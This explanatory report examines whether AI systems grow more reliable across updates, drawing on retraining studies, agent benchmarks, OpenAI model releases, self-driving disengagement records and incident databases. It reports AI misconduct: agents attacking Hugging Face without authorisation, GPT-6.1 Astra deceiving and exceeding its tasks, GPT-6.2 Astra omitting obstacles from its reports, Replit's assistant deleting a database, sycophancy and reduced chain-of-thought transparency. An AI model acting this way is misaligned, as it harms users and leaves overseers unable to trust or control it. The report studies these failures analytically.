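| Disparity error, under 10 metres | 1.61 | 1.38 |
| Disparity error, over 20 metres | 1.42 | 1.50 |
| Precision score for locating cars in 3D | 44.75 | 42.62 |

The average error fell because the updated model was much better at close range, but it was slightly worse at long range, where most of the cars are. Small disparity errors also matter more there, because depth is inversely proportional to disparity. A disparity error that changes an object's estimated depth by 10 centimetres at 10 metres would change it by about 1.6 metres at 40 metres.

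The other system sorts posts from the Chinese social network Weibo into eight subjects. The new upstream model's own accuracy rose from 86.9% to 87.3%, but the accuracy of the whole system fell from 92.4% to 92.1%. Accuracy improved for five subjects but fell from 91.7% to 86.0% for posts about crime, even though the upstream model had become better at recognising them. The small overall drop could be due to chance in a single training run, but the fall of almost six points for crime is harder to explain that way.

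In the camera system, the "retrained" model used a different loss, and in the text system it was a different kind of neural network, so neither example is retraining in the usual sense of training the same model again on newer data. The experiments show that improving a component can fail to improve the whole system, but they didn't measure how often this happens with routine retraining.

Wang and Machida also ask whether a team should retrain an upstream model that has deteriorated while the system still works well enough. Their mathematical model assumes a 25% chance that retraining will push the system below its required performance. They compare a progressive policy, which retrains anyway, with a conservative one, which waits until the system's output is no longer good enough.

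With most of the values tested, the progressive policy kept the system above its target more of the time, while the conservative policy gave longer periods without interruption. A team that counts breakdowns and a team that counts hours of poor service could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same retraining policy. The 25% is an assumption, and a team would need its own record of past updates to replace it.

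### Agents released over two years

The broadest recent comparison, *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), tested 15 models as AI agents. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released the models between early 2024 and mid-2026. The agents attempted 165 general tasks from the GAIA benchmark, such as finding facts on the web and working with files, and 26 customer-service tasks from τ-bench. They attempted each task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions, changed data formats and made some tools fail.

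The overall reliability score improved only slightly over the two years, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. Accuracy improved faster than reliability.

The score is not a failure rate, however. It combines consistency, robustness to changed conditions and how well an agent's stated confidence matches its results. Rabanser and colleagues designed it to be independent of how often the agent succeeds. If an agent succeeds in a proportion p of its attempts at a task, for example, they calculate its consistency of outcome as

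(2p − 1)²

An agent scores 1 if it succeeds five times out of five or fails five times out of five. Four successes give 0.36 and three give 0.04. The newer models could therefore fail much less often than the old ones without scoring much higher on this measure.

The newest models were much less likely to break the rules of the customer-service tasks, for example by changing a booking without authorisation. Incorrect charges and refunds were still the most common violation. The newest models' stated confidence was also closer to their actual success rate. Consistency hardly improved, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a larger model has more ways to attempt a task, so its results vary more.

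Low consistency also makes negative flips harder to identify. Suppose a company runs the same agent twice on 1,000 tasks, each of which it completes 80% of the time. On average, 160 tasks will succeed the first time and fail the second, and another 160 will do the reverse. If the company had installed an update between the two runs, it might blame the update for 160 new failures that were due to chance. It should run each version several times and compare success rates, but even five attempts per task give only a rough estimate. An agent with an 80% success rate on a task will succeed in all five attempts about a third of the time, and in three or fewer about a quarter of the time.

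Faults in the test can also cause apparent failures. An earlier study had found errors, including wrong answer keys, in 24 of τ-bench's original 50 airline tasks, so the researchers used only the other 26. Accuracy was clearly higher on these. When a task's answer key is wrong and a new version starts solving the task correctly, the comparison records a negative flip.

The 15 models come from three companies, and most are replacements for earlier models, not patches to them. The results show how the industry's products changed, but not whether any particular retraining removed the failures it was meant to remove.

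### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the company's failed update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. The new version, released on 24 and 25 April 2025, was noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

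The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including better use of memory and more recent data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In what it called an early assessment, OpenAI said it believed the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

Changes that pass when tested separately can fail when combined, even if they don't interact. Suppose 3% of a chatbot's replies are sycophantic, and its developers will accept up to 5%. Three changes that each add 1.5 points would each pass alone, at 4.5%, but together they would raise the rate to 7.5%. Developers who test the combined version can catch this, but only if they measure sycophancy.

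OpenAI's standard tests of the combined version looked good, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the release process included no test for sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called that the wrong decision.

The user trial was a poor check on this fault because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which were also among the new training signals. A version trained to win approval will tend to do well in a test that measures approval. Testing ten times as many people would have made the result more precise but no more likely to reveal the problem.

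By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the system prompt that night to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let problems such as deception or unreliability block a release, even when user trials look good. It had previously used its deception tests mainly to track progress.

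### From GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6.2 Astra

Across successive versions of OpenAI's models in 2026, some improvements lasted and others did not. The company released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September as the successor to GPT-5.6 Sol. During a cybersecurity exercise that summer, hundreds of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face without authorisation, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*. OpenAI used the incident to design a test of whether a model goes beyond its authorised target when a task is difficult or impossible. OpenAI reports that, without the safeguards used in its public service, Sol did so in 48% of cases and Astra in none.

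OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also reports that Astra was more resistant than Sol to jailbreaks, inputs designed to get round a model's safety limits. Astra handled unsafe requests more safely while refusing fewer harmless ones, so that improvement did not come from refusing more. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol.

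This is good evidence that an update can remove a large share of a known kind of failure. But a model that passes OpenAI's test may still exceed its authority in other settings. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found Astra more likely than Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks on software suppliers in simulations. This is the opposite of OpenAI's result, although the two tests concern similar behaviour.

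OpenAI's overview reports the halving of flags without giving the counts, so the drop could be due to chance if the counts were small. A fall from 200 flags to 100 would be very unlikely to be luck, but if both versions were equally likely to be flagged, a split at least as favourable to Astra as 10 to 5 would happen about 15% of the time. OpenAI also found that Astra was less likely than Sol to reveal incriminating information in its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. If the flags depended partly on that reasoning, flags could have fallen partly because misbehaviour had become harder to detect.

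OpenAI planned to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October, but confirmed on 28 September that it would not (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). According to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026), the new version showed more deceptive behaviour than its predecessor and sometimes did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without asking first.

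Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company had improved the model in another respect by reducing "model laziness", a tendency to slacken when a task gets difficult, Mint reports. Persistence can conflict with staying within limits. An agent that lacks permission to open a file, for example, can report the obstacle or look for another way in, and training that rewards finished tasks may encourage it to look for another way in. The plate reader's developers faced a similar trade-off when they moved a threshold, which reduced one kind of misreading but increased another.

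OpenAI planned to keep the underlying model and train it further, according to Asianet Newsable. On 17 November it released GPT-6.2 Astra and presented it as its most capable model for complex professional work, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). OpenAI's safety report compares the new version with GPT-6 Astra, the last version it had released. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the report's main findings in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. GPT-6.2 Astra performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, particularly those involving work by agents, so the earlier gains over Sol seem to have mostly survived the update.

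However, GPT-6.2 Astra was worse than GPT-6 Astra in two ways. It was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. This resembles the inaccurate reporting that had helped to stop GPT-6.1, so seven more weeks had not completely removed that kind of failure. It was also less resistant to jailbreaks in some areas, although resistance had improved from Sol to GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI responded by changing which high-risk requests the model refuses, and Mowshowitz judges that this partly solved the problem.

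### What regression tests and staged releases can prevent

A regression suite is a set of test cases, often past failures, that developers run on every new version before release. It works best for known failures where the right answer is clear. For example, OpenAI reran jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing on GPT-6 Astra to check that they no longer worked. If an old failure returns, developers can find it before users do and decide whether to retrain, patch or cancel the release.

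OpenAI released the GPT-4o update in 2025 with no release test for the behaviour that went wrong. In 2026, it tested whether GPT-6.1 stayed within scope and reported honestly, and treated poor results as a reason to stop. The tests did not prevent GPT-6.1 from getting worse, but they helped keep its failures from reaching the public.

A regression suite is unlikely to catch failures that nobody has thought of. Suppose an update adds a fault that affects 1 in every 10,000 requests. A suite of 1,000 requests drawn at random from actual use has only about a 10% chance of including a request that triggers it. Pan and colleagues recommend retesting the affected parts of the system after any change. Programmers can often trace those parts in ordinary software, but retraining a model may affect its output for any input, so the team has to choose what to retest largely by judgement.

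A test suite can also become less useful if developers train the model on its cases, because the next version may pass by learning only those cases. Developers therefore need to keep some cases out of training. Models may also recognise that they are being tested. OpenAI found more signs of this in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra, according to the extracts that Mowshowitz quotes. He expects test results to become more misleading, and argues that a new version may therefore be worse than the last even if their scores are similar.

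In a staged release, a company gives the new version to a small share of users first. Suppose a service receives 10 million requests a day and the new version has a fault that affects 1 in 10,000. A full release would cause about 1,000 failures on the first day. If only 1% of requests go to the new version, the fault will cause about 10 failures, which is enough to find it if users report the failures or the software detects them automatically.

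Many failures of language models are harder to notice, because a wrong answer can look like a right one. If the company relies on reviewers who read 1% of the 100,000 requests in the first stage, they will see 1,000 requests and again have only a 10% chance of seeing a failure. A staged release limits how many people encounter a new fault, but the company still has to check for the right kind of fault, as OpenAI's trial of GPT-4o showed.

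The company can also run both versions on the same real requests and show users only the old version's answers. This reveals negative flips directly, though some may be due to chance, without exposing users to the new version's errors. Agents are harder to test this way because their actions change the systems they work on, so the new version needs a simulated copy of those systems.

A staged release also makes a rollback easier, because most users still have the old version. But a rollback restores only the model, so it would not bring back data that an agent had deleted. Rabanser and colleagues mention such a case, in which Replit's coding assistant deleted a live database despite instructions not to. An update that gives an agent more freedom to act therefore needs more testing before its first real task than an update to a chatbot's tone.

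## Do road tests of self-driving cars show reliability growth?

Road tests show that some companies' self-driving cars needed their drivers less often per mile as testing went on. They do not show how much of this came from fixing faults, or whether the cars became less likely to crash. Most of the evidence comes from California, where the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) has since 2014 run a programme for testing self-driving cars on public roads with a driver in the seat who can take control.

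### Why California's record is useful

For years, California required every company in the programme to report its disengagements, events in which a test car leaves autonomous mode or its driver takes over. The companies also had to report how many miles their cars drove each month. Unlike the open-source bug reports, the record therefore has both the events and the exposure that a growth model needs. The companies kept changing their software while the cars were on the road, so the record also covers many rounds of finding and fixing faults.

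The record of disengagements is also large. In *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data*, Min, Hong and colleagues (2022) count 62 companies with test permits by July 2020, 34 of which reported disengagements in the two years to November 2019.

The record is harder to analyse because companies reported monthly mileage but not the distance a car had driven when each disengagement happened. They also didn't say which software version was running, so outsiders can't compare one version with the next.

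### Forecasting the last third of the months

Merkel studied the two companies with the most test miles in California up to 2017. Waymo, formerly Google's self-driving car project, had driven 1.4 million miles, and General Motors' Cruise had driven about 141,000. No other company had reached 10,000.

Merkel fitted the Musa-Okumoto model and the S-shaped Gompertz curve to Waymo's and Cruise's cumulative disengagements. With the Musa-Okumoto model, the typical gap between the curve and the actual count was about 2.5 disengagements for both. With the Gompertz curve, it was 5.7 for Waymo and 7.6 for Cruise. The S-shaped curve probably fit worse because the cars ran into problems from their first day on the road.

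A close fit is weak evidence, so Merkel also fitted the models to the first two-thirds of the months and compared their forecasts with the data from the remaining months. The fitting routine found no plausible Gompertz curve for either company. The Musa-Okumoto forecasts were broadly right, but too low for Waymo and too high for Cruise. Their 95% limits were wide, particularly for Cruise.

Cruise's forecast was a harder test than Waymo's because Cruise was driving more. Waymo was moving much of its road testing to Arizona and drove less in California towards the end, so the last third of the months contained relatively few miles in which its forecast could go wrong. Merkel did not compare either forecast with a simpler rule, such as assuming that the latest disengagement rate would continue, so it is hard to say how much the growth model improved the predictions.

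### Eight models and one company

Zhao and colleagues fitted eight growth models to a longer Waymo record, with 528 disengagements over 51 months. After each disengagement, they used the earlier data to forecast the median distance to the next one, which is the distance the car has a 50% chance of exceeding.

Most of the models were biased. The Goel-Okumoto model was too optimistic and the Littlewood-Verrall model too pessimistic. Both had tended to show the same biases with ordinary programs. The Musa-Okumoto model had the least bias. Zhao and colleagues then recalibrated all the models, which brought most of the forecasts close together, with medians of 7,000 to 8,000 miles by the end of the record. The recalibrated Goel-Okumoto model was still more optimistic than the others, and its forecasts had been less accurate since about the 400th disengagement.

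If the distances between disengagements follow an exponential distribution, a median of 7,000 to 8,000 miles means an average of about 10,000 to 11,500 miles. The average is higher because a few gaps are very long.

The forecasts were tested less thoroughly than they appear to have been. Growth models of this kind need the distance between successive events, so Zhao and colleagues placed each month's disengagements at random points in that month's mileage, then repeated the analysis to see whether the placement mattered. Random placement spreads the events within each month as a Poisson process would, so the analysis couldn't have detected a real cluster, such as ten disengagements in one afternoon. With about ten disengagements a month on average, most of the 528 gaps were partly artificial, although the slow trend from month to month was real.

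### Modelling each car

From December 2017, the published reports gave the date of each disengagement and identified the car. Min and colleagues could therefore model individual cars from four companies over the next two years. They gave car i the intensity

λᵢ(t) = λ₀(t) · xᵢ(t)

where xᵢ(t) is the number of miles, in thousands, that the car drives on day t, and λ₀(t) is the company's disengagement rate per thousand miles on that day. If the rate is 0.1 and a car drives 50 miles a day, the model expects one disengagement every 200 days.

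In this model, the rate depends on the date instead of the number of miles driven so far. That suits companies that improve their software between drives. Waymo, for example, also tests in simulation and on private roads, so it can fix its cars' software without driving more public miles.

Min and colleagues tried three standard curves for λ₀(t) and a flexible curve made by joining short pieces. The disengagement rates at Waymo, Cruise and Pony AI fell over the two years, Waymo's from nearly 0.1 per thousand miles to about 0.05 and Cruise's from 0.2 to about 0.05. Zoox's stayed at about 0.6.

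Pony AI's disengagement rate seemed to fall from 10 to 0.1 per thousand miles, but the starting figure is very uncertain. All of its disengagements in the first 200 days came from two cars that each drove about 10 miles a day. None of the three standard curves fit its record well.

The three standard curves fitted the Waymo data almost equally well. The flexible curve fitted better, which suggests that the rate rose and fell in ways that none of the standard curves allowed.

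Min and colleagues also compared disengagements per mile between cars from the same company and found almost no difference within any company. Their data did not include speed, road type or vehicle model, so they could not test whether those affected the rate.

### Measuring the trend month by month

Pan and colleagues reanalysed the same 479 disengagements in 2026, using the cleaned file that Zheng and colleagues distribute. They added up each company's events and miles by month and fitted a much simpler model. The expected number of disengagements in month t is

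μₜ = xₜ · e^(α + βt)

where xₜ is the number of miles driven that month. The rate per mile is e^(α + βt), so its logarithm changes by β every month. If β is −0.07, the rate falls by about 7% a month. Suppose a company expects 10 disengagements in one month and then doubles its driving. With the same β, it should expect about 18.6 the next month, because twice the miles outweigh the lower rate.

The maximum-likelihood estimates of α and β make the fitted counts match the actual counts in both total and average month. β is negative if the disengagements came earlier than expected from mileage alone.

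#### Standard errors

The standard error of β measures how far chance would typically move the estimate. If the counts follow a Poisson process and the expected events are spread evenly over k months, the standard error is about

1 / √(n(k² − 1)/12)

for n events. The square root is also the denominator of the Laplace statistic for grouped counts. Waymo had 224 disengagements in 24 months, which gives a standard error of about 0.010. Its real mileage was uneven, and Pan and colleagues calculated 0.011.

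But disengagements in road tests may cluster more than a Poisson process would predict. Suppose roadworks appear on a route that a company's cars use every day, and the cars can't get past them without help. The company might record a dozen disengagements in a week from one problem. This causes overdispersion, which means that event counts vary more than they would in a Poisson process.

To measure it, Pan and colleagues compared each month's actual count, Nₜ, with its fitted count:

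φ = [Σ (Nₜ − μₜ)²/μₜ] / (k − 2)

A month with 15 disengagements and a fitted count of 9 contributes (15 − 9)²/9 = 4 to the sum. If the counts are Poisson, their variance equals their mean, so the average contribution is about 1 and φ should be close to 1. Over 24 months, φ rarely exceeds 1.5 by chance.

Waymo's dispersion parameter, φ, was 2.03. The usual correction, quasi-Poisson, multiplies the standard error by √φ, which raises Waymo's from 0.011 to 0.016. With this much extra variation, 224 disengagements provide only as much information about the trend as 110 independent ones.

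#### The four companies' trends

The table gives the results, with the yearly changes worked out from the monthly slopes and their standard errors.

| Company | Events | Events per 1,000 miles | Monthly slope, β | φ | Standard error | Change in rate per year (approximate 95% range) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 0.083 | −0.021 | 2.03 | 0.016 | −22% (−47% to +13%) |
| Cruise | 154 | 0.120 | −0.072 | 1.09 | 0.012 | −58% (−68% to −44%) |
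| Pony AI | 43 | 0.225 | −0.146 | 2.99 | 0.042 | −83% (−94% to −53%) |
| Zoox | 58 | 0.593 | +0.008 | 1.12 | 0.023 | +10% (−36% to +89%) |

Cruise and Pony AI clearly improved by this measure. Zoox's range is so wide that its rate could have fallen by a third each year or nearly doubled. Waymo's estimate is negative, but its range includes zero. Its slope is 1.3 standard errors below zero with the correction for overdispersion and would be 1.9 below without it, still just short of the usual threshold of about 2. Pan and colleagues conclude that Waymo should keep monitoring its rate and not report progress.

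Waymo had the most disengagements of the four companies but the lowest rate per mile, because it drove 2.7 million miles while Zoox drove fewer than 100,000.

#### Two readings of the Waymo data

The two analyses agree for Cruise. The best standard curve in Min and colleagues and the straight line in Pan and colleagues both fall to about a fifth of their starting values over the two years. For Waymo, one analysis reports an improvement and the trend in the other is not distinguishable from zero, although both use the same disengagements.

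Part of the reason is the shape of the curve. With Min and colleagues' parameter values, Waymo's best standard curve rises from 0.076 to 0.094 per thousand miles over the first eight months, then falls to 0.056. Fitting a steady percentage change to such data will give a shallow slope, and the months that depart from that trend will raise φ. But a curve that can only fall fitted Waymo's record almost as well, so the early rise may not be real either.

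The analyses also handle random variation differently. To estimate the uncertainty of their flexible curve, Min and colleagues repeatedly gave each car a random weight and refitted the model. This allows for differences between cars, but not for a bad month that affects the whole fleet. Since the cars hardly differed, Waymo's extra variation probably came from causes shared across the fleet, such as a software update or a change of routes. The monthly analysis allows for such causes only by widening the standard error, and Pan and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot identify them.

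Waymo's rate may therefore have fallen over the two years, perhaps by a lot, but the record is too irregular to be sure.

### Software faults and perception errors

In *Approach for a reliability proof of autonomous vehicles compared to human drivers*, Jäger, Krolo and Jäger (2025) separated Waymo's disengagements by reported cause. They used cars that started testing in San Francisco between April 2019 and November 2022 and measured time from each car's first day of testing.

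Disengagements that Waymo attributed to software discrepancies became more frequent at first, then clearly less frequent after about six months. Crow's power law fitted this pattern badly, because under it a rate can rise throughout or fall throughout but cannot rise and then fall. Jäger and colleagues therefore did not use it to make a forecast.

Disengagements caused by perception errors, in which the car's cameras, radar or laser sensors failed to detect objects accurately, did not become less frequent. After about 100 days, they settled at a nearly constant rate of one per car every four years. Per mile, they became more frequent for cars that had driven over 18,000 miles.

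We would expect this difference if engineers can remove ordinary programming faults but find it much harder to eliminate a learned model's errors. However, the evidence for that explanation is weak. Software discrepancies appeared in the reports only between January 2021 and April 2022, so the fall could partly reflect a change in how Waymo classified causes. The perception category also includes sensor problems unrelated to learning.

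Measuring from each car's first day also treats those first days as equivalent, even though a car that joins the fleet in November may start with much better software than one that joined in January. Jäger and colleagues had no data on software versions and assumed that all the cars in their software analysis ran the same version. They note that version data would have let them choose a more suitable group of cars for forecasting.

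### What a disengagement measures

The number of disengagements depends on the test drivers as well as the car. Suppose that in every 100,000 miles a car meets 40 situations it would handle dangerously. Its test drivers take over in 36 of them, and also take over 80 times when the car would have driven safely. The company then reports 116 disengagements.

The company then tells its drivers to avoid unnecessary takeovers. They now take over 30 times when the car would have coped, but they also hesitate more and take over in only 32 of the 40 dangerous situations. The company reports 62 disengagements, a fall of 47%, and a growth model would show rapid improvement. The car hasn't changed, and the number of dangerous situations in which nobody takes over has doubled from four to eight.

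Better software could have a similar effect without any instruction. Zhao and colleagues point out that drivers are likely to trust an improving car more and pay less attention, which makes them less able to take over when needed. They say that treating disengagements per mile as a measure of safety is wrong and potentially dangerous, partly because it would encourage companies to improve the number instead of the car.

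Disengagement rates also depend on where the cars drive. Suppose a car has 0.5 disengagements per thousand miles in a city centre and 0.05 in the suburbs. If the company raises the city's share of its driving from 20% to 60%, the overall rate more than doubles, from 0.14 to 0.32. Merkel expects companies to start in easy conditions and move on to bad weather and heavier traffic, which would hide some of the reliability growth. A company could also make its record look better by moving to easier conditions. Differences in routes also affect comparisons between companies. Zoox, which had the highest rate of the four, tested in downtown San Francisco.

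Combining data from different companies can create another kind of false trend. *How to Promote Autonomous Driving with Evolving Technology* (2025), a study of how to price self-driving cars, reports that California's disengagement rate fell by about 29% from 2022 to 2023, and therefore assumes that an upgraded system is 1.3 times as reliable as the original. But suppose one company has 0.1 disengagements per thousand miles, another has 2, and each drives a million miles. If the first company then doubles its driving, the combined rate falls by 30%, although neither company's cars have improved.

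#### No fixed link to crashes

We could convert disengagement rates into crash rates if the number of disengagements per crash were constant. *Impact of Level 2/3 Automated Driving Technology on Road Work Zone Safety* (2025) repeats an estimate of one accident for every 178 disengagements, but its totals for California, more than 160,000 disengagements and more than 100 accident reports, suggest a ratio closer to one in 1,600.

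The ratio of disengagements to accidents is unlikely to stay fixed. An earlier study by Favarò and colleagues, which Merkel discusses, found that Waymo's accidents up to 2017 rose in proportion to the distance driven. Disengagements became much rarer per mile over those years, so the ratio must have fallen.

Merkel argues that the cars may still have improved. The test drivers prevented many of the accidents that the early cars would have caused, and other road users caused some of the rest. If a car gets better and its driver intervenes less, the two together may crash as often as before. The crash rate in tests with a driver is therefore also a poor measure of the car's own improvement.

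Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, found that when an assessor knows too little about past failures, the data can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions even if the assessor tries to use them conservatively. An analyst therefore cannot make up for missing information about disengagements just by adding a safety margin.

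### The case for disengagements as a planning measure

Defenders of disengagements as a measure mostly want to use them to manage testing, where their main advantage is that they are common. Waymo had 224 in two years, enough to estimate a trend, though not very precisely. Serious crashes are too rare for that. Disengagements are also fairly easy to identify, whereas it can be difficult to decide who caused a crash.

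Merkel adds that a company has to reduce disengagements anyway before it can remove the driver. Even if some takeovers are overcautious, customers are unlikely to accept a car that regularly puts them in situations they consider too risky. He also thinks it plausible that disengagements rise and fall with the crashes the car would cause without a driver, but he calls for more research on this.

A company could use the trend to plan its next few years of testing. Cruise's rate was about 0.05 per thousand miles at the end of November 2019. If it had continued to fall by 7% a month, it would have reached 0.01 in about 22 months, or between 17 and 33 months using the 95% range for the slope. If the trend continues, that range is useful for deciding how many test drivers to hire.

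A company's own engineers can also avoid some of the problems outsiders face, because they know which software each car was running, where it drove and what instructions the drivers had. They can replay a takeover in simulation to see whether the car would have coped, and count only the cases in which it wouldn't.

Zhao and colleagues also recommend growth models for planning, as long as someone keeps checking the forecasts. But they reject the models for deciding whether a car is safe enough, because that decision depends on much rarer events and on the software now in the car. Merkel is more hopeful that the models could help regulators, but he warns against making a specific disengagement rate a condition of approval, because companies might then change their software and instruct their drivers to avoid disengaging in marginal situations.

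### Crashes without a driver

Once a company removes the test driver, nobody in the car can prevent a crash, so the crash rate is a better measure of the car itself. Jäger and colleagues counted 21 crashes involving Waymo's driverless cars in San Francisco from March 2022 to February 2024. Waymo reported 1.24 million driverless miles, which gives one crash per 59,000 miles.

For comparison, Jäger and colleagues used a study of human ride-hail drivers in the same city, who had one crash per 15,400 miles between 2016 and 2018. They also read the crash reports and judged that the Waymo car was at fault in five cases, or one per 248,000 miles. They estimated that the human drivers were at fault in one crash per 30,800 miles, assuming that drivers are mainly responsible for half of the crashes they are in. They concluded that the driverless cars were at least as reliable as the human drivers.

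Jäger and colleagues estimated a single crash rate for the whole two years, so their result does not show whether reliability grew. Even if they had divided the period in two, 21 crashes would be too few to show a moderate trend. If the crash rate had halved between two periods with equal mileage, we would expect about 14 crashes and then 7. But a fall at least that large would happen about 9% of the time even if the rate had not changed. With only the five crashes in which the car was at fault, a fall from four to one or larger would happen by chance about 19% of the time.

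*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) looked for a trend over a longer period. It divided incidents involving self-driving cars by the 23.4 million autonomous miles that companies reported in California from December 2020 to November 2024. The rate fell by 0.023 incidents per million miles each month. If there were no real trend, chance would produce a slope at least that steep, up or down, about 27% of the time.

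The rate is also seriously flawed because it divides incidents from several jurisdictions by miles driven only in California. If companies expanded in Arizona while their California mileage stayed the same, the calculated rate would rise even if the cars were equally safe in both states. The incidents include near misses and software anomalies as well as crashes, so the trend is not strictly a crash trend.

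Neither analysis separates the incidents by software version. To test for reliability growth across versions, an analyst would need the crashes and miles for each release and some record of where and when the cars drove. An overall rate can fall because a new version is better, the company has moved to easier streets, or other drivers have learned how the cars behave.

### California's new reporting rules

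California has dropped the disengagement reports. The DMV adopted new regulations on 28 April 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *California Department of Motor Vehicles adopted autonomous vehicle regulations*. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the old reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights". They covered every deactivation of autonomous mode, including routine and precautionary ones.

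Companies testing with a driver must instead report what the DMV calls a "dynamic driving task performance relevant system failure". This is a malfunction or degradation that prevents the system from reliably doing its part of the driving, and companies must report it only when the test driver takes over in response. Takeovers made as a precaution, while the system is working normally, no longer count.

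According to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, companies must now also report hard braking, immobilised cars, more details of collisions, and miles travelled. The exact duties depend on the type of permit and whether the car needs a driver, as Inside Global Tech notes. Some of the regulations applied immediately, while others take effect in stages, according to Autonomous Vehicle International.

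The new reports should depend less on how cautious the drivers are. Hard braking is also common enough to show a trend, and it doesn't require a driver to take over. But the definition of a system failure could leave out some of the most important errors that learned models make. If a car's perception model mistakes a cyclist for a road sign while its sensors and computers are working, the company might not class this as a malfunction or a degradation.

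The change also ends the old series of disengagement counts. System failures are a narrower category than disengagements, so the first counts under the new rules will probably be lower even if the cars are the same. An analyst who joined the two series and fitted a growth model would mistake the change in definition for an improvement in reliability.

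## Can AI incident reports show whether a system is becoming more reliable?

Public AI incident reports cannot show by themselves whether a system is becoming more reliable. They describe failures, but not how much people used the system or how many failures went unreported. A company that records its own system's failures and how much each version is used can compare failure rates between versions, although it may take a long time to see enough failures to be sure of the result.

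### Why reports can triple while a system improves

The number of incidents reported in a given period is the product of three quantities:

reported incidents = exposure × failure rate × share reported

Suppose an AI agent carries out 10 million tasks in its first year and fails seriously in 20 of every million. People report a tenth of these failures. In the second year, the number of tasks triples, the failure rate halves and the share of failures reported doubles.

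| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 10 million | 30 million |
| Failures per million tasks | 20 | 10 |
| Failures | 200 | 300 |
| Share reported | 10% | 20% |
| Reported incidents | 20 | 60 |

Reports triple, although each task is half as likely to fail. Total failures also rise by 50%, so the agent does more harm overall even as it becomes more reliable. A reader with only the two report counts could not tell this case from one where use and reporting stayed the same and the failure rate tripled.

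Published totals are just as ambiguous. Stanford University's AI Index counted 149 incidents in 2023, 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026), which quotes these figures, takes the rise as a sign that companies are deploying AI faster than anyone can check its safety. That may be true, but the count grew by a factor of 2.4, and if use and reporting together grew by more than that, the average failure rate fell. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries that runs its own incident monitor, notes that incidents have received more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news. That share would also fall if journalists wrote more about other AI topics, such as companies' profits, so the decline doesn't show that systems have become more reliable.

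In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) tried to separate use from harm for one type of incident. They asked how often chatbots encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it, when US users sought support. Matching entries in the public AI Incident Database rose from 2 in 2024 to 12 in 2025. Matching entries in the OECD's monitor rose from 8 to 77, but after Mengesha and colleagues removed duplicates and general articles, one individual case remained in 2024 and three in 2025.

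They then estimated the totals from OpenAI's published figures and from web traffic. The number of relevant conversations grew from about 4 million to 12 million, and the number with a harmful response grew from 2.4 million to 4 million. That share therefore fell from 60% to about 33%, while the databases showed rises ranging from threefold to nearly tenfold.

The estimated improvement came almost entirely from OpenAI's tests of successive models, not from the databases. From these tests, Mengesha and colleagues inferred harmful responses in about 60% of conversations until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. They applied these percentages to every company's chatbots. The tests used especially challenging conversations, so the percentages for ordinary ones were probably lower. Allowing for rough errors in all their estimates, Mengesha and colleagues put the probability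 that use had grown and harm per conversation had fallen at 59%. They gave a 10% probability to both having risen, and the remaining 31% to no clear result.

### What the main collections hold

The AI Incident Database relies on volunteers, who mostly submit news articles they happen to read. Human editors then group the articles into incidents. The database had 1,460 incidents when Mengesha and colleagues described it in 2026. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm in which an AI system is implicated. The editors record public allegations without ruling on every factual claim. One entry may describe a single injury or hundreds of similar cases.

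The OECD's monitor is mostly automatic. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains that a news service sorts more than 150,000 articles a day into events. Language models then classify the AI-related events as incidents (actual harm), hazards (potential harm) or neither. Mengesha and colleagues found 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in the monitor.

This process can create false trends in two ways. The monitor adds articles to an event for only four days, and later ones are likely to become separate events, so a death in March and a lawsuit about it in June could count as two events. The OECD also replaced its older machine-learning techniques with language models in November 2024. Until it finishes reclassifying the earlier entries, a rise or fall across that date may come from the change in method.

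The other two collections are more technical. For *The Agent Incident Registry*, Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) gathered public reports about AI agents from 17 kinds of source, including security advisories, court records and the press. They started with 602 candidates and had 487 records after merging duplicates. Each record had to have a retrievable source and a supporting quotation. But 285 are weaknesses that security researchers disclosed or demonstrated, and only five of those involved harm to a real person or organisation.

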